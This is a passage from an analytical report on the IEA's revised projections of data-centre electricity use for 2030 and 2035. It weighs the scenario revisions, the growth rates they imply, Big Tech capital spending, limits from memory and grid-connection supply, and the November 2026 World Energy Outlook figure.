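The Headwinds Case is harder to reconcile with it, since its figures rose by 25% for 2030 and 33% for 2035. A later slowdown can explain the 2030 increase. Suppose electricity use rises steadily towards the Base Case's 945 TWh, then growth slows to 8% a year, the rate in the original Headwinds Case. If growth slowed after 2027, use would reach about 800 TWh in 2030, and if it slowed after 2028, about 850 TWh. The new figure of 833 TWh lies between the two.

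The delay explains only part of the increase for 2035. The other 62 TWh comes from faster growth after 2030. In the original Headwinds Case, electricity use almost levelled off after 2030, growing by 6% in total over five years. The same growth from the new 2030 figure of 833 TWh would give 880 TWh in 2035, but the new projection is 942 TWh.

The annexes also divide each case among the three types of data centre, and the changes at this level are more surprising. The table gives 2030 electricity use in TWh, first from the April 2025 version and then from the April 2026 version.

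| Case | Hyperscale | Colocation and service provider | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 479, then 404 | 482, then 380 | 303, then 225 |
| Base | 378, then 378 | 355, then 355 | 213, then 213 |
| High Efficiency | 397, then 390 | 385, then 371 | 10, then 107 |
| Headwinds | 279, then 275 | 246, then 303 | 144, then 255 |

In the High Efficiency Case, enterprise data centres account for the whole increase. The original version projected that their use would fall from 106 TWh in 2024 to 10 TWh in 2030 as their owners moved to more efficient buildings. Closing nine-tenths of the world's enterprise capacity in six years was never very plausible, and became less so when enterprise use rose by 8% in 2025. The new version projects enterprise use of 107 TWh in 2030 and 37 TWh in 2035. Projected use at the other two types of data centre combined is slightly lower than before.

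In the Headwinds Case, the hyperscale figure hardly changed, and two-thirds of the increase is again at enterprise sites. Their use in 2030 went from well below the Base Case to 42 TWh above it, and is even higher than in the Lift-Off Case. This may be because businesses keep their own server rooms for longer when AI spreads slowly and new cloud capacity is scarce. Enterprise buildings are also less efficient. The average PUE for 2030 in the Headwinds Case rose from 1.28 to 1.33, which accounts for about 32 TWh of the 164 TWh increase. Spencer and colleagues do not discuss the shift in their account of the four cases.

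The new enterprise figure looks too high for a slow-growth case. To reach 255 TWh in 2030, enterprise use would have to grow by 17% a year from 2025, twice as fast as it did that year and about three times its average rate between 2020 and 2024. Growth in hyperscale use would meanwhile slow from 20% to less than 7% a year. If enterprise use instead kept growing at 8% a year, it would reach about 169 TWh in 2030, and the Headwinds total would be about 747 TWh, roughly 200 TWh below the Base Case rather than 112 TWh.

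### Growth needed from 2025

To match any of the four updated cases, electricity use would have to grow from 485 TWh in 2025 by a smaller percentage a year than the 17% of 2025, but by at least as many terawatt-hours a year as it did then. The table gives both measures, along with the growth needed to match the original cases from the same starting point.

| Case | 2030, April 2026 (TWh) | Growth needed per year (calculated) | Average added per year (TWh, calculated) | Growth needed per year to reach the April 2025 figure (calculated) |
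|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 | 16% | 105 | 21% |
| Base | 945 | 14% | 92 | 14% |
| High Efficiency | 868 | 12% | 77 | 10% |
| Headwinds | 833 | 11% | 70 | 7% |

In the Base Case, electricity use grows more slowly in percentage terms than it did in 2025, but the average yearly addition is a third larger. If the percentage rate stayed constant, use would rise by 69 TWh in 2026, the same amount as in 2025, and the yearly addition would reach 118 TWh in 2030. Growth of 14% a year in total use is compatible with growth of about 25% a year at AI-focused centres.

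Simple extrapolations from 2025 give totals for 2030 both above and below the Base Case. If data centres' electricity use grew by 17% a year, it would reach about 1,060 TWh, more than in the updated Lift-Off Case. If the yearly increase itself kept growing by 13 TWh a year, as it did between 2024 and 2025, use would reach 1,025 TWh, also above that case. If use rose by 69 TWh every year, it would reach 830 TWh, almost the same as in the Headwinds Case.

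The original Headwinds Case described a slowdown in the industry's expansion, with data centres' electricity use growing by an average of 42 TWh a year from 2024 to 2030, less than in either 2024 or 2025. In the new version, electricity use keeps growing at the pace of 2025, the year of fastest growth so far. Installed capacity rises from 114 GW in 2025 to 200 GW in 2030, or about 17 GW a year, which is also the amount added in 2025.

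The data will take several years to show which case is closest. If use grew at a constant rate in each case, the four totals for 2026 would lie between 540 and 561 TWh, a spread of 21 TWh. The totals for 2027 would be 48 TWh apart. The true spread would probably be smaller, since Spencer and colleagues project that the lower cases will diverge from the Base Case late. The estimate for 2025 alone is uncertain by perhaps 39 TWh, so no figure for 2026 could rule out any of the cases, although a total far outside all four would be informative.

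### Is the new range wide enough?

The 175 TWh range between the IEA's highest and lowest cases for 2030 is too narrow to show how uncertain electricity use in that year is. The IEA gives no probability that actual use will fall within it.

All four IEA cases start from the same estimate of use in 2025, so the range between them leaves out uncertainty about current use. Gartner's total for 2025 is 8% below the IEA's. If the IEA's 2025 estimate were wrong by that much but its growth rates were right, the Base Case figure for 2030 would be off by about 76 TWh, more than the 63 TWh gap between the Base and Lift-Off Cases.

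Berkeley Lab's main projection for the United States in 2030 is 223 TWh above the IEA's, a larger difference than the one between the lowest and highest cases in the IEA's updated range for the whole world. Replacing the US figure in the IEA's Base Case with Berkeley Lab's would raise the world total to about 1,170 TWh. That is well within the range the IEA published in April 2025 but 16% above the updated Lift-Off Case. Gartner's projection of 980 TWh falls inside both ranges.

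The case for lowering the top of the range is stronger than the case for raising the bottom. Factories and grid connections take years to build, which can limit growth for much of the period to 2030. No similar constraint keeps growth from slowing, since companies can cut server orders within months. The IEA itself warns that the pace of growth will be sensitive to market sentiment and expected returns on AI. A low case in which the industry keeps adding as much capacity every year as it did in 2025 leaves little room for such a slowdown.

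Grid planners who want to test their plans against weak demand might therefore do better to use the original Headwinds figure of 669 TWh, which would require growth of about 7% a year from 2025. Use has grown by around 12% a year since 2017, but a fall in investment could slow growth to about 7%.

### The November 2026 outlook

The *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects somewhat higher data-centre electricity use in 2030, roughly 1,000 TWh in its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) gives the same total and describes it as double the current level. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

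Taken at face value, 1,000 TWh is 55 TWh above the Base Case and 8 TWh below the Lift-Off Case that the IEA had published seven months earlier. To reach it by 2030, use would have to grow by 15.6% a year from 2025, adding an average of 103 TWh each year. A 6% revision is modest for an energy projection, but the April range is so narrow that this one covers most of the gap between the Base Case and the Lift-Off Case.

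The figure may also simply be rounded. To the nearest hundred, a projection of 950 TWh rounds to 1,000 TWh, as does 970 TWh, which is twice the 485 TWh used in 2025. In June 2026, the IEA still described its central outlook as close to the 2025 trajectory, in slides that drew on work by Spencer and colleagues. If the IEA did raise the projection, it probably did so between June and November.

The share of growth going to AI facilities is weak evidence of a real increase. In the Base Case, AI-focused data centres account for roughly 67% to 70% of growth between 2025 and 2030, calculated from the limits on their use in 2025. Three-quarters of an increase from 485 to 1,000 TWh would be about 386 TWh, some 60 to 75 TWh more than those centres add in the Base Case. Growth at all other data centres would be slightly lower than in the Base Case. This would mean the IEA raised its projection only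 for AI. But "about three-quarters" is also a rounded share, and "AI facilities" may not mean exactly the same thing as "AI-focused data centres".

The two projections cover the same sector and year but come from different kinds of scenario. The Stated Policies Scenario covers the whole energy system and takes account of a broader range of policies than those already in force, which the Outlook covers in a separate Current Policies Scenario, as IIR's *World Energy Outlook 2025* explains. The Base Case covers only data centres and assumes current regulation. The four cases are not forecasts, and neither are the Outlook's scenarios, as the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* says of the 2025 edition.

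These differences probably matter less for data centres than for coal or electric cars. Energy policy affects where companies build and how quickly a site can get power, but the number of servers in the world depends mostly on chip production and demand for computing. The November figure can therefore be roughly compared with the Base Case, though some of the 55 TWh difference may come from rounding and different policy assumptions rather than revised expectations for AI.

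Kitson attributes the growth mainly to AI's energy needs and mentions no change in the IEA's assumptions since April. Asianet Newsable lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth, all of which Spencer and colleagues had already described. The published explanation for the higher November figure is therefore much the same as for the April one.

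## Why record investment left the central projection almost unchanged

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and planned to invest about 75% more in 2026. Spencer and colleagues reported both figures in April 2026 but kept the Base Case at 945 TWh for 2030. They argue that more spending cannot quickly increase the supply of memory chips, transformers or grid connections, so shortages will limit growth for several years. This is a good argument against a projection far above the Base Case, but it is weaker against one only 5% or 10% above it.

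### The case for a higher projection

The investment planned for 2026 was $715 billion, more than the roughly $600 billion the entire US energy sector invested in 2024. At the start of 2026, developers also had plans for enough commercial data centres to at least double the world's installed capacity. At least 37 US states offer tax incentives for data centres, and the European Commission wants to triple the European Union's capacity within five to seven years.

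The companies have since raised their budgets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the 2026 spending plans that four of them gave investors.

| Company | January 2026 ($bn) | July 2026 ($bn) | October 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
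| All four | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their total for the year will be nearly three times that of 2024, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 budgets of five companies at up to $828 billion. If the fifth is Oracle, as in the IEA's count, those budgets have grown 16% since April and are about twice what the same companies spent in 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has told investors to expect a "significant increase" in 2027, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*.

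The Base Case already includes very rapid expansion, so these numbers look less surprising beside it. It projects that installed capacity will rise from 114 GW in 2025 to 226 GW in 2030, so a project pipeline that would double capacity is roughly what the IEA already expects. Spencer and colleagues also estimate that the growth they project requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, an average of $780 billion a year.

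### How much capacity the money buys

An advanced AI data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including its computing equipment. At that price, $828 billion would pay for 17 to 21 GW. The Base Case needs an average of 22 GW a year, but other companies build data centres too.

The five companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, enough to pay for 8 to 10 GW. The IEA estimates that world capacity grew by 17 GW that year, which leaves roughly 7 to 9 GW for everyone else. If the others added the same amount in 2026, the total would be 25 to 27 GW. That is above the Base Case average, but most of the difference would disappear if the cost per gigawatt rose by about a quarter.

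Equipment costs have been rising. EMARKETER reported that Amazon cited the price of memory when it increased its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion. An unknown part of the record spending therefore pays for higher prices rather than more equipment. Some of the money also goes to land and buildings that will not hold working servers until 2027 or 2028, and some to warehouses and other things unrelated to computing.

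### Waiting times for equipment and grid connections

Spencer and colleagues list several things that developers cannot get quickly at any price.

| Requirement | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| Transformers | two to three years on average |
| Gas turbines | around five years |
| Grid connection | five to ten years in many places |
| New chip factory | about two years to bring into operation |
| High-bandwidth memory | shortage until at least late 2027 |

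Developers can wait for several of these items at once, so a site's opening date depends on the longest wait rather than the total. Data centres that opened in 2026 had mostly secured their equipment and connections years earlier, so growth can be fast today even though waits are long. The current waits will mainly affect sites due to open from about 2028, when most of the growth in the Base Case is still to come.

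Some developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. In the United States, they have proposed 47 GW of onsite gas plants for data centres, and satellite images indicate that about a fifth of the projects have at least begun clearing land. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But gas plants need turbines, which are also scarce, and a site that relies on its own plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, in case a unit fails or demand jumps. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter commentary on the April report, gives a total of 70 GW for onsite power proposals of all kinds, of which only 5.6 GW was under construction.

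According to the same commentary, equipment makers are cautious about building new factories and will mostly expand existing ones. A manufacturer that builds a turbine factory for the AI boom could be left with unused capacity if the boom ends, so it has good reason to prefer a long backlog of orders. Shortages may therefore last longer than demand alone would suggest.

The conflict in the Middle East has added another risk to chip production. Factories need helium for cooling, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the conflict damaged its plants in early 2026. Chip makers have so far relied on stocks and other suppliers.

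### The memory limit

AI accelerators depend on high-bandwidth memory, and each generation needs more of it. The leading GPU systems of 2023 had less than 150 gigabytes, and those of 2027 will have more than 1,000. Producing a gigabyte of this memory also takes three times as much factory capacity as producing a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Production could not keep up with demand, so memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'.

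Analysts estimate that current memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI-ready servers a year through 2027. This limits how much electricity use new AI servers can add, however much companies spend. If buyers spend twice as much on a fixed supply of memory, the price doubles and the number of new servers stays the same.

The limit can be converted into electricity. If the servers run at half their rated power on average, in buildings with the PUE of 1.13 that the IEA estimates for hyperscale sites, one year's production would use:

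25 GW × 8.76 × 0.5 × 1.13 ≈ 124 TWh a year

Data-centre electricity use grew by 69 TWh in 2025, so annual growth could not reach several times that amount before 2028 unless conventional servers or heavier use of existing equipment provided the additional growth.

Spencer and colleagues describe the 25 GW limit set by memory supply as "broadly in line" with the capacity added in the Base Case. Total installed capacity does grow by an average of 22 GW a year in that case, but this includes cooling equipment and conventional servers. The IEA expects manufacturers to ship only around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, with 2.2 times as many accelerators as in 2025. If shipments grew at a constant rate until then, they would reach about 11 GW in 2026 and 12 GW in 2027, about half the limit.

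If manufacturers shipped 25 GW of servers in each of 2026 and 2027 and then returned to the constant-growth path, about 27 GW of extra servers would be in use by 2030. They would add about 133 TWh to the Base Case, bringing the total to almost 1,080 TWh, which is more than even the updated Lift-Off Case. This calculation is rough, because the IEA may expect shipments to rise faster at first and because 25 GW is a maximum. Still, it indicates that memory supply alone does not hold growth down to the Base Case, and that scarce power or weaker demand for AI would also have to limit it.

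### Why the Texas queue is a poor forecast

Grid operators keep queues of projects that have applied for a connection, and news reports sometimes treat these queues as forecasts of demand. In December 2024, the Texas operator, ERCOT, had 63 GW of large electricity users in its queue, about three-quarters of it data centres. The queue grew to 130 GW four months later and to more than 230 GW by January 2026, compared with a record demand in Texas of 85 GW.

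Developers could not build all of this by 2030. The Texas queue is slightly larger than the 226 GW of capacity the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2030. In the Base Case, US data-centre capacity grows by 48 GW between 2025 and 2030. Even if all of that growth were in Texas, it would cover only about a fifth of the queue.

Applying for a grid connection costs little compared with building a data centre. Because the wait may last years, a developer has good reason to apply early, to apply in several places for a project it will build only once, and to request more power than it will need at first. Each application requires a technical study, so many speculative applications lengthen the wait for serious projects, which encourages others to apply even earlier.

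A longer grid-connection queue shows that more developers want power, but not how many have the land, customers and money to use it. Many grid operators now ask for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready. These rules could halve a queue without any change in construction, and a forecaster who relied on the queue would wrongly conclude that demand had collapsed.

Better rules could also bring real projects online sooner. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 GW of projects were stalled in grid-connection queues worldwide in early 2026, including wind and solar farms, batteries and large electricity users. The agency estimates that better use of existing grids and more flexible connection agreements could make room for up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term. Long connection waits are therefore partly due to regulation,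 which governments can change faster than they can build transmission lines.

### Debt and local opposition

The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres with cash from their businesses. Spencer and colleagues expected the 2026 budgets to use almost all of that cash. AI companies borrowed around $200 billion in 2025 and will have to borrow more. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell 95% to $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI*.

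Because the companies now need outside money, lenders and shareholders can slow construction, which they could not do before. Investors became more cautious in late 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes renewed worries about spending in October 2026. Demand for AI computing still exceeded supply in early 2026, but analysts could not yet link the investment to clear returns, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026).

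But the companies have made promises that are hard to undo. Five of them have committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Meta's future lease payments for AI data centres rose from $183 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter. Some of these payments will probably be due after 2030, so the total doesn't measure construction before then, but the commitments make a sudden stop less likely.

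Local opposition has so far had a smaller effect. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion. At $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, that is 2 to 2.5 GW, compared with the 10 GW that US data centres added in the whole year. Delayed projects can still go ahead, and a developer turned away by one county can try another. But opposition may grow as sites become larger. Of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city with at least 100,000 people, according to an IEA presentation of June 2026.

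### Evidence from the rest of 2026

Both spending and signs of shortage increased after April 2026. Spending by the four companies in Fitzgerald's table rose by 22% between the second and third quarters. The companies probably bought more equipment, since prices alone are unlikely to have risen that much in three months. But Amazon's comments about memory costs suggest that chip makers were still selling everything they could produce. Spending is an indirect measure of chip output, and it becomes less reliable when prices change faster.

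In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. This physical limit had changed its plans very little by then, since the cut was only 3% of its budget.

The *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 counts 93 large AI data centres with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). If developers completed all 93 and ran them at the IEA's average capacity factor of 48%, they would use about 210 TWh a year, or about two-thirds of the growth the Base Case projects for AI-focused data centres between 2025 and 2030.

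It is less certain whether the grid can supply them. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak, according to a summary of the same Outlook on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Such plans can mean little, as in Texas.

The Outlook still lists the shortages the IEA described in April, including those of memory, chip packaging and grid connections, so they seem to have eased little. If its higher total for 2030 is not just due to rounding, the IEA has concluded that growth could be somewhat faster despite the shortages.

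### Is the Base Case too low?

Much of the argument that the IEA is too cautious rests on the IEA's own figures. If the five companies kept spending $828 billion a year, they alone would invest $4.1 trillion between 2026 and 2030, more than the $3.9 trillion that Spencer and colleagues estimate for the whole world. The memory supply also appears to be enough for about twice as many accelerated servers in 2027 as a steady path to the IEA's 2030 figure would require.

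Some regional projections look low as well. The Base Case has data-centre capacity in the Middle East rising from 0.4 GW in 2025 to 0.7 GW in 2030, although developers there plan to build almost 10 GW. One completed gigawatt-scale site would exceed the projection for the region. In Europe, capacity grows by about 60%, from 17 to 27 GW, while the European Union's project pipeline is 2.3 times its current capacity. The IEA has reason to discount early plans, especially in a region at war, but these projections can hold only if very few of those plans succeed.

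The Base Case already requires the industry to add more capacity per year, on average, than it did in 2025, its fastest year so far. A growing share of investment will also have to replace worn-out equipment. If accelerated servers last about five years, as Berkeley Lab assumes, by 2030 companies will have to replace those they bought from 2023 to 2025, and that spending won't add to the total in use. Cumulative investment therefore overstates how much capacity will grow, particularly if prices keep rising.

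An earlier IEA projection is another reason for caution about raising the figure. Its January 2024 projection for 2026 now looks about 86 TWh too high, even though investment has since exceeded most expectations. More efficient chips and software could also let companies meet demand with fewer servers, and investors could lose patience before the planned sites open.

On balance, the evidence from 2026 favours a central figure somewhat above 945 TWh. The shortages make 1,200 TWh in 2030 unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against 1,000 or 1,050 TWh, which would require average growth of 16% or 17% a year from 2025, about the same as in 2025. Server shipments in 2027 will be the most useful early test. If manufacturers ship close to 25 GW of accelerated servers that year, and operators can power them, the Base Case will almost certainly be too low. Shipments of around 12 GW would mean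 the IEA was right to hold it steady.
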